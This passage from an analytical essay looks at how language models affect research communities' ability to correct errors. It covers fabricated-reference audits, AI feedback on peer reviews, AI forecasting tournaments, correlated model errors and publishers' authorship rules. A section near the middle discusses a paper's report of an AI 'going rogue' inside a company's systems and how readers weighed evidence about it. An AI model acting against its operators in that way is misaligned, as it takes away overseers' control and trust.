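Work on the EA Forum by Brooks and two colleagues could be a starting point. On a fellowship from the Future of Life Foundation, they collected the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. They grouped the posts into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 topics, built a tool for tracking keywords over time, and used embeddings to find users who write similar comments. They offer to share the data and code. They didn't estimate what share of the text was model-written or test whether the range of topics had narrowed, and nobody else seems to have published a test of narrowing for the forum.

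The collection's weakness as a baseline is that people were already using models in 2024. It could show how the forum changed after 2025, but a comparison with unassisted writing would need posts from before ChatGPT's release. Topic counts on a forum this size also depend on a few people. In July 2025, "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk", and one user had written 1,134 comments. Counting each author once per topic would reduce their influence.

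The same project produced something like Qiu's loop on a small scale. It led to a writing assistant with five AI reviewers, designed around qualities associated with high karma on the forum. If many authors revised their drafts to satisfy these reviewers, new posts would come to resemble the ones readers already liked, and anyone who later updated the reviewers would base the changes on those new posts.

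Hao and colleagues' classifier wouldn't work for a study of alignment research, because it would count nearly every empirical alignment paper as using AI. The study would have to measure help with writing separately from help with choosing questions. Help with choosing questions leaves little trace in the text, so researchers would probably have to ask authors about it. To avoid the problem that Renault and colleagues identified, researchers should record model use in one year and measure the breadth of topics in the next. They should also compare heavy and light users who study the same systems, since a new model release can draw everyone to one topic.

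A study of breadth would have to count distinct questions and arguments rather than topics. Eight posts titled "Is deceptive alignment likely?" might make eight different arguments or the same one eight times, and they would get the same topic label either way. People who don't know which posts were written with a model's help could sort them by question and argument, at least for a sample of a few hundred. The sample should include rejected posts, because otherwise the effects of moderators' decisions will look like changes in what people think about.

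Programmes that train new alignment researchers could also run a small experiment. They could ask a random half of their applicants to write down three project ideas before consulting a model and the other half to write theirs afterwards, then count how many different questions each group proposes.

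## Audits of how errors enter and get caught

Some of what people in any field write will be wrong, so a group's epistemic agency also depends on how well its members correct each other. For an error to be corrected, another person has to read the passage, notice the problem and object, and the author then has to answer and revise.

An error survives if any one of these steps fails. Suppose readers look closely at half of the passages that contain errors, notice half of the errors there, and raise half of those they notice, and authors fix 80% of the errors raised. Authors would then fix 10 of every 100 errors. If a model checked every passage and noticed 90% of the errors, but readers still raised only half of those, authors would fix 36. The model would have missed only 10 of the 64 errors left.

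Drafting with models could make the early steps harder. Authors who use models probably write more, so readers have more to read. Holzwarth and colleagues also warn that people who only proofread a model's draft may reflect less and leave sloppy arguments in it. An author might otherwise have caught those errors before anyone else saw them.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references. These are much easier to count than sloppy arguments, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, while readers disagree about which arguments are sloppy.

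In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues checked 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers for fabricated references. They work for GPTZero, which sells the software they used, so they benefit from finding a problem. The software flagged references it couldn't find online, and a person then examined them. The company lists 100 fabrications from just over 50 papers, each of which had passed at least three reviewers.

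One reference credits "Nanda, N." with a 2023 paper on induction heads in GPT-2. Neel Nanda wrote several similar articles that year, but none with the cited title. Another reference lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", which suggests nobody read the reference list before submitting the paper.

A fabricated reference is one of the few things in a text that directly show a person skipped a check, though it's less clear which check. One team whose paper was listed replied that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, and named the real paper they had meant to cite. They may well have read it. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, 41.5% of whom copied and pasted reference entries without checking them. Other authors may never have looked for the work they cited. Asking authors what the cited work found would help to distinguish these cases.

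### How common fabricated references are

The largest audits cover biomedicine. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked the references in papers that appeared in PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. Their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the reference's title and other details. If these didn't match, it searched for the title in four databases. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of them had the title, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

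Of 97.1 million references checked, the software classed 4,046 in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and had reached one in 277 by early 2026. Of the references the software classed as fabricated, 91% really were. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the researchers didn't estimate what share of all fabrications the software found (its recall). The audit also couldn't determine the cause, which might include paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent papers) and careless use of models.

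Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central and recorded the fraction with no match. Some real references fail to match because of misspellings or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the rate from before language models as a baseline. For example, if 1% of references had no match then and 1.4% have none now, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to fabrication. This method estimates the rate of fabrication across a whole archive without determining whether any particular reference is fake.

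By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, as it did in Topaz's audit. Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. The excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of model use (correlation 0.44), which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. A change in what people cite could also raise the unmatched rate, although the researchers tried to remove references to non-academic sources.

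The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references in PubMed Central. In late 2025, Topaz's audit found about 51 per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of the references it checked (about 39 per paper). That is about a twentieth of Zhao's rate. The most likely reason is that Topaz's software skipped the 23% of references without a usable identifier. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspected that the most blatant fakes were among these. It is plausible that a little over 1% of the skipped references were fabricated, which would be enough to account for the whole difference.

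Several audits have examined computer science conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covered ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports its rates by year. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked NeurIPS and three other conferences with their own software, RefChecker.

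| Audit | Papers | Share with fabricated references | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HalluCitation Matters* | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 | People checked every candidate |
| Shmatko and colleagues (vendor) | NeurIPS 2025 | At least 1% | People checked every listed reference |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | About 5% with two or more | Software that searches databases and the web |
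| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, 2025 | 0.2% | Software with 91% precision |

The two NeurIPS figures are compatible, because GPTZero published only 100 of the hundreds of fabrications it says it found, while Russinovich and colleagues count "likely" fabrications.

These audits mostly find many papers with a few fabricated references each. In Topaz's audit, 91% of the affected papers had one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. So the main cause is probably ordinary authors not checking what a model gave them, rather than a small number of people faking whole papers.

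Fabricated references were also much rarer in papers by large teams. A larger team has more people who might look at the references, though it may also have more experienced researchers.

### An audit that corrected itself

In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter posted an audit of 50 arXiv surveys of language model research, which reported that 17.0% of the surveys' citations did not lead to a source. A reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures. İlter re-examined the data in response, and the result did not hold up.

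*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) attributes the false reports to errors in reading references from PDF files. The software sometimes lost the space between a paper's identifier and the text after it, looked up the two as one long identifier, found nothing and reported a fabrication. Some of the other "citations" it flagged were fragments of tables. İlter repeated the audit with the source files for the surveys' PDFs and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). None of the 939 citations that the first version had flagged was a fabrication. That version had also extracted no references from 16 of the surveys, including three that contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

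İlter gives a 95% range of 0.08% to 0.25% for the corrected rate. The true uncertainty is larger, because that calculation treats the references as independent and 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from two papers. Of the 50 papers, 4 contained a fabrication, and the range for that share is about 3% to 19%.

Every step of the correction is visible in this case. A reader noticed that two numbers didn't fit together and asked about it, and the author responded with a new version that lists the withdrawn claims. A language model later helped by drafting verdicts on 326 doubtful references, which İlter then reviewed. But the correction began with a reader's question about how the author had got a number, and it took about ten months.

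Other checkers make similar mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 hand-checked references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 of the sound references but missed 15 of the 33 with problems.

False flags like these would overwhelm a conference's organisers. If 50 of 10,000 references were fabricated and RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would catch 48 and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. Russinovich and colleagues used a stricter definition of fabrication and a further web search, so their error rate was probably much lower. Even so, a person needs to confirm what these programs find. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, researchers reviewed 464 candidates and confirmed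 30.

More careful software won't remove the need for that person. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were "chimeric", meaning they combined details of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two of these had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so a program that checks only whether the identifier works would have approved them.

### From noticing to revising

Looking for fabricated references now costs only about four cents per paper with RefChecker, but the later steps haven't improved nearly as much. In the *GhostCite* survey, 44.4% of researchers said they take no action when they come across a suspicious reference.

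Formal review doesn't reliably catch these references either. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. The rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones, but moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were presumably reacting to other signs of poor work. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the fabrications remained in the published versions.

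Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers when Topaz's team did its audit. This doesn't show that publishers were indifferent, because the figure doesn't distinguish those who ignored a complaint from those who never received one. For many of these papers, the audit may have been the first time anyone noticed a problem.

People also disagree about what the revision should be. Former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because its authors are responsible for all of it. Topaz prefers a correction when the reference is incidental and a retraction when the conclusions depend on it, as they might in a paper where 18 of 30 references were fake. The NeurIPS board held that such references need not invalidate a paper. The blog post *machine learning research is not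 serious research* (2026) objects that authors who leave no time to check a model's references either don't understand the errors models make or don't prioritize accuracy. Since machine-learning researchers usually do understand these errors, the post concludes that tolerating fabricated references tempts authors to keep taking the risk.

The blog post seems right about what a fabricated reference reveals, but that doesn't mean journals should retract every affected paper. A proof can be sound even if its author was careless about the bibliography. A reader who finds a fabricated reference has good reason to check the rest of the paper more closely, especially the parts that only the authors could have verified.

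A faulty reference becomes harder to correct over time because other papers copy it. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), some of the 18 fakes have already reached systematic reviews that inform medical care. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent papers that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a title as real if several papers consistently cite it, so it would miss a fabrication that had spread widely enough.

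### Models as help for reviewers

The best evidence that models can help correct errors comes from a randomized trial at the ICLR 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system tested, which reads a paper and a review of it, then privately sends the reviewer suggestions. It flags vague criticisms that need more detail, passages in the paper that may answer the reviewer's questions, and rude remarks. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 propose suggestions, and three more merge, criticise and format them. Further tests block feedback that only repeats the review or offers nothing constructive. Processing each review cost about 50 cents.

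The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Of the 18,946 reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This 17-point gap slightly overstates the effect, since it excludes the 3,521 selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the system rated them good enough already. If those reviewers revised at the control group's rate, about 24% of the whole selected group revised, and the effect was closer to 15 points. Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions in all.

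Researchers who didn't know which reviews had been revised rated the revised ones as clearer and more informative than the originals. Authors and reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions afterwards, and reviewers were more likely to change their scores. The feedback therefore seems to have helped reviewers make objections and authors answer them. For example, a reviewer who names the earlier paper, instead of only writing "This is not novel," gives the author something specific to answer or address in a revision.

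It's much less clear that the feedback helped anyone find more errors. The researchers designed the system to improve points a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones, so a flaw the reviewer missed would usually go unnoticed. This limit also left reviewers to judge the paper themselves. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used such a tool in a live review process, and found both tensions and opportunities. They recommend designs that protect reviewers' expertise, agency and responsibility.

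Having a model write the whole review is riskier. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews from ICLR 2026 criticized unclear writing less and gave higher scores. If the author used the same model to draft the paper, the model may also miss its own mistakes.

Human reviewers also make things up. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for unsupported statements in reviews, which the researchers ran on 13,803 human-written reviews from NeurIPS 2024. They checked 200 flagged statements by hand. Some were real errors of the kinds they had defined, while others were false alarms in which the reviewer was only quoting an exaggerated claim from the paper. A program that processes the review without the paper can't distinguish the errors from the false alarms.

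Models can also search for errors in papers that have already passed review. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao and colleagues cite, used a language model to measure how many errors published AI papers contain. A search like this could find errors that no reader had time to look for, but somebody still has to judge the results. If nine in ten flags are correct, an author who receives ten should expect about one false alarm, and has to understand the paper well enough to recognise it.

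### A report of a model going rogue

Readers may be unable to check a report of what happened inside a company's systems the way they can check reference lists and formulas. LessWrong users ran into this problem when they discussed a paper that described an AI "going rogue". One user gave several reasons to doubt the story, including that someone at Pangram had run the paper through a detector, which classed most of it as human-written but the rogue AI passage as model-written.

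Another user replied that AI detectors are notoriously unreliable, and showed Pangram flagging a paragraph that the user had just written by hand. A LessWrong moderator pointed out that the paragraph began with "As an AI language model", so the flag was little evidence of unreliability. A deliberately chosen example can show that false positives are possible but not how often they occur. Ruby's test on 1,226 old LessWrong passages, which produced none, is much better evidence of their frequency. Before hearing about the scan, the moderator had also thought that the passage read like a model's writing.

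The contrast within the paper strengthens the case that a model wrote the passage. If Pangram had misclassified these authors' own style as a model's, it would probably have flagged other sections too. The comparison is imperfect because different coauthors may have written different sections, and a story reads differently from a description of methods.

But the flag is only weak evidence about whether the incident happened. A model could have invented or embellished it, or a researcher could have given a model accurate notes and asked for a readable account. Suppose a reader thinks the story is 80% likely to be accurate, and believes that authors have a model write up 30% of accurate stories and 60% of inaccurate ones. Learning that a model wrote this one should lower the reader's estimate to 67%. If authors used models equally often for both kinds of story, it should stay at 80%.

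The argument about the detector gave people better reason to think a model wrote the passage, but it left the incident unresolved. Logs of the model's commands and network traffic would be direct evidence. So would answers from an author who was there and could explain who first noticed the behaviour, what they thought was happening, and which innocent explanations they ruled out.

### When a correct text is not enough

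Checking a text and questioning its author can give different results. Software can confirm that every reference in a paper exists even if no author has read them. An author who can explain the argument well may still have a fabricated entry in the bibliography.

Automated checks work best on errors that someone can define in advance. Zhao and colleagues consider non-existent references among the easiest errors to catch, and think that real references cited for claims they don't support are more common and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, also told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are the "tip of the iceberg". To find a misused reference, a reader has to know what the cited paper found and why the citing author thought it relevant, and asking that author is often the quickest way to learn why.

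Having an author doesn't guarantee an explanation either. İlter could trace most of the first audit's errors but couldn't reproduce some of its statistics from the archived data, which also lacked the version of the software that had labelled some citations as "confirmed hallucination". Good records can partly make up for what an author can't explain, whether a person or a model wrote the draft.

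The later steps of correction are unusually easy to study on a forum, because objections, replies and revisions are mostly public. Researchers could collect EA Forum comments that identify a specific error, and record whether the author answered, whether the answer dealt with the objection, and whether the post changed. They could then compare posts labelled "Mostly AI-written" with unlabelled posts on similar topics. If people answered objections to their labelled posts just as well, a high share of model-written text would be a poor sign that the forum was losing its ability to correct itself.

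## Forecasting tournaments and debates about AI timelines

Events can prove a forecast wrong even if no reader objects to it. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed how often respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would come next. A long enough record of scored forecasts can show which analysts to believe when their credentials can't.

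Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus make scoring possible by specifying in advance which outcomes would count for each question, and forecasters answer with probabilities. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score is the same whether a person or a model chose the probability, so readers who only want to know what will happen have little reason to ask who wrote the forecast.

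### How close the best bots are to the best people

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and AI systems. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a system by the startup Preseen came third, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). The next Cup, which ended in September, was the first that an AI won. AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

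Luck matters a lot over fifty questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August. If those ten were equally good and only luck decided their final order, AI systems would take both top places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). The chance would be somewhat higher if the bots made similar forecasts, because their scores would then tend to rise and fall together. The result is therefore as consistent with a rough tie between the best people and the best bots as with a lead for the bots.

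A comparison between teams chosen in advance depends less on who got lucky. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b/p),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to yes. The last column of the table converts each season's average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals thought 80% likely.

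| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if professionals said 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

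The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, came to much the same conclusion as Wilson's comparison. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to clients and so has an interest in the answer, disputes that conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, and describes a case in which superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts about the Federal Reserve and turned out to be right.

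One case is weak evidence about accuracy, and Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus's professionals lead by a large margin no longer holds. But the point about market prices matters for epistemic agency even if the bots score well. A market price reflects the judgment of the people who traded, so a bot that stays close to the price is partly repeating their conclusions. If those people stopped trading because the bot seemed good enough, both the price and the bot's forecasts would get worse.

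### What shared models do to a crowd

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Combining forecasts helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. The mistakes cancel less if many people consulted the same model.

Suppose *n* forecasters each have an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. To find the variance of their average error, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by *n*²:

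[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ten forecasters make independent errors, each with variance σ², the error of their average has variance 0.10σ². If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.6, the variance is 0.64σ², about the same as for 1.6 independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters barely helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a variance of 0.60σ².

This may also help explain why, in Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. With independent errors of equal size, going from 10 forecasters to 274 would cut the variance from 0.10σ² to below 0.004σ², which could offset the effect of adding much weaker bots. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance would fall only from 0.64σ² to 0.60σ², so adding even slightly weaker bots could cancel the benefit.

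In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured such correlations by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

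That correlation overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Even two people who know nothing about the questions and guess independently would have highly correlated errors. If half the questions resolve yes and each person picks probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's errors and the guessing contributes 0.04. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. Spiro compares the models with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but that range comes from earlier research. A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

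Questions with settled answers avoid this problem, because no chance event adds the same error to every answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with a fixed set of answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Lawyers might choose the same wrong answers, so this result also needs a comparison with people. Still, these results are fairly good evidence that taking the most common answer from several models protects against error less than it seems to.

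Results on forecasting questions are harder to interpret. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median of 12 models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people, but on only 31 questions. Douven asked 15 models, without internet access, 254 yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always forecasting 50%.

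A regression that learned to weight the models scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors were less like the others' (correlation 0.48), and its weights were almost unrelated to each model's accuracy. Douven concludes that the benefit comes from combining models that make different mistakes.

Much of the improvement over 0.313 may come simply from avoiding confident forecasts, which would help on questions the models knew little about. Douven also extracted a short formula from a neural network trained on the same task. It subtracts one model's probability from another's and puts the difference *x* through 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, the result is always between 27% and 73%. This formula scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression.

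The people trading on Manifold did much better than the models. Even when Douven used market prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, the models' average had about twice the market's Brier score on the main set of 208 questions (lower scores are better). This result is weak evidence about the best tournament bots, which can search for news.

### People who forecast with a model's help

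In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues let people consult a model while forecasting. People with a GPT-4 assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker model. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped. Spiro takes the study to show that a model's forecast can be an informative anchor, a number that people start from and then adjust. Starting from the same number could make people's errors more correlated, but Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that forecasts became less diverse.

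The question of diversity needs a precise answer, because a small rise in correlation can undo a large gain in individual accuracy. Suppose 50 people forecast alone, with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. Their average has a variance of 0.216. A model then cuts each person's variance by a quarter, to 0.75, but raises the correlation to 0.5. The variance of the average becomes

0.75 × (0.5 + 0.5/50) = 0.38.

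The crowd's forecasts have become much worse, even though every person in it has improved. A rise in the correlation from 0.20 to about 0.27 would be enough to cancel the crowd's whole benefit from the model. An experiment with a handful of questions could easily miss a change that small.

The spread of people's forecasts doesn't settle the matter either. Douven points out that a wide spread of estimates is different from independent errors. If everyone learns from a model that a bill has already passed, their forecasts will bunch together because they are all closer to the truth.

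Spiro looked for signs that models had influenced the Metaculus community, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community prediction before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023 and checked whether it had moved towards what the three models predicted. The community's predictions had moved slightly in that direction (correlation 0.20), but both the community and the models were also moving towards what actually happened. After allowing for that, the community moved about 0.2 points towards the models' predictions for every 10 points between its old prediction and theirs, with a 95% range from −0.3 to 0.7.

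This is weak evidence that models had no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and ChatGPT had been public for only about two months by the later date. Forecasters couldn't yet consult any of the models Spiro tested. A median also hardly moves when a few people copy a model.

Spiro found no narrowing in the community's predictions, but the test measured how much the predictions varied from one question to another. That variation could stay the same even if the forecasters on each question had all come to agree.

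### What Metaculus asks of people and bots

Metaculus bars bots from winning prizes unless a competition's own rules allow it. People may use AI tools, provided their final submissions "reflect their own decisions and understanding", so a forecaster can have a model do all the research. This requirement is closer to epistemic agency than LessWrong's rule about wording is.

The rule is also very hard to enforce. If one person reads a model's research, weighs it and settles on 35%, and another copies 35% from a bot, their submissions are identical and no detector can distinguish them. Metaculus could ask prizewinners to explain a few of their forecasts and say what would have changed them. It already contacts winners for paperwork such as proof of identity and tax forms before paying them, so a short conversation wouldn't add much work.

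The rules for discussion were looser in early 2025, when Metaculus' *Community Guidelines* didn't mention AI-written comments. They called for useful, relevant comments and prohibited spam and plagiarism, but didn't specify whether posting a model's reasoning as one's own counted as plagiarism. They also described the site as a place where "forecasts and individual track records speak for themselves". That is reasonable where scores exist, because readers who doubt a comment can look up how accurate its author's forecasts have been.

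When Metaculus started its bot-only contests in 2024, it counted a bot's forecast only if the bot also posted a rationale. Under that rule, 274 bots answering 300 questions each would post more than 80,000 rationales. Anyone measuring the model-written share of comments on Metaculus would have to exclude these, because they aren't evidence of whether people there had stopped thinking for themselves.

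### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns events that are many years away or may never happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how much worse it does on other kinds. His first example is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many claims about AI policy have the same form, such as the claim that a one-year pause in AI development would halve the risk of catastrophe. Whether or not the pause happens, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

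Readers may learn little about a forecaster's reliability even from an unconditional forecast of catastrophe. Suppose one person gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036, another gives 20%, and a reader trusts them equally. If 2036 passes without a catastrophe, the reader's trust should shift only slightly after ten years of waiting, to 55% in the first person and 45% in the second, because they had given that outcome 98% and 80%. A catastrophe would count ten to one in favour of the second person, but readers might not survive to use that evidence.

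AI timeline forecasts are somewhat easier to score, since each year without powerful AI counts against people who expected it by then. But forecasters may disagree about whether a system qualifies as powerful, and the scores come too late for anyone deciding what to do now. So readers have to judge the reasoning, and their opinion of the forecaster matters more.

Model-written reasoning is therefore a bigger concern in debates about AI timelines than in forecasting tournaments. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes rationales from three companies' AI systems beside forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community, and lets readers filter the questions by whether they have resolved. Readers can use the resolved questions to see which system's arguments tended to support the correct outcome, and decide how much to trust its other arguments. Nobody can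 do this yet for an argument that AI will transform the economy by 2035.

Shared errors are also harder to find without outcomes. In a tournament, repeated scoring would eventually show whether people who used the same model agreed because the evidence was strong or because they had all copied the model's mistake. Ten matching forecasts that powerful AI will arrive in 2032 cannot be scored until it is too late for the result to be useful.

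A model may also repeat mistakes that people already make. Spiro found that the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of the event by an average of 25 percentage points on 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. The models' average error on technology questions was almost the same. The sample is tiny, and the pattern disappeared in the community's later forecasts. But if people and models share a bias, someone who asks a model for a second opinion will become more confident but no more accurate.

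People who disagree about AI timelines can test part of their disagreement with short-term forecasts. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2030 and someone who expects it after 2050 probably also disagree about what AI systems will do in the next year, so each could publish probabilities for a dozen possible developments and score them when the year ends. If they chose the probabilities without a model's help, the exercise would also show whether they hold the views in their essays. It is still unclear how well accuracy on one-year questions predicts accuracy on twenty-year forecasts, for people as well as for models.

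## Rules of journals, conferences and preprint servers

Readers can't check a twenty-year forecast in time to use the result, so they judge arguments partly by where they appeared and who accepted them. Since late 2025, arXiv and the main machine-learning conferences have been changing what they accept, mostly because of language models. Some of the new rules concern whether people did the thinking in a paper, or can at least answer for it. Others only reduce the number of papers, which can lower the share written by models without changing how anyone works.

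### Who answers for a paper

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in February 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. arXiv and NeurIPS have similar rules. In 2025, NeurIPS let authors use any tool but held them fully responsible for the text, figures and methods.

This ban on AI authorship applies no matter how much a model contributed. Khanna, Putterman and Song could list only themselves as authors of the minimum-spanning-tree paper, although a model had generated its main ideas. A byline therefore identifies the people who vouch for a paper, who may not have produced its reasoning.

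Vouching for a paper means little if careless authors face no penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty in a series of posts that FlowingData (2026) reprinted. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check a model's output, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will. Dietterich's examples were invented references and comments left in by the model, such as a note to fill in a table with the real numbers. He justified the heavy penalty by saying that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

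arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv asks for prior peer review "in a number of cases", depending on the offence, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. It holds coauthors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. When the author list runs to thousands, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

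Joint responsibility gives every coauthor a reason to read the paper, which is probably the rule's most useful effect. Its weakness is that an author can easily find fabricated references with a program such as RefChecker and replace them with real papers they haven't read. If many authors do this, fabricated references will become rarer, and their absence will be weaker evidence that somebody checked the argument.

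In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban, because thousands of manuscripts a year may qualify and staff would have to judge each one and answer appeals. At two hours each, 5,000 manuscripts would be full-time work for five or six people. Punishing only a few authors would take less work, but would leave authors with little to fear. Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomed the ban in the same article because research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them.

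### What authors disclose

Most disclosure rules depend on authors volunteering the information, and one study suggests that few do. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran the detector Originality.ai on 7,251 articles published between January 2022 and March 2025 in *JAMA Network Open*, which requires authors to disclose the use of AI. The detector flagged 195 articles (2.7%), and the monthly share reached about 11% by March 2025. Authors disclosed that a model had helped with the writing in only six of the 195 (3.1%).

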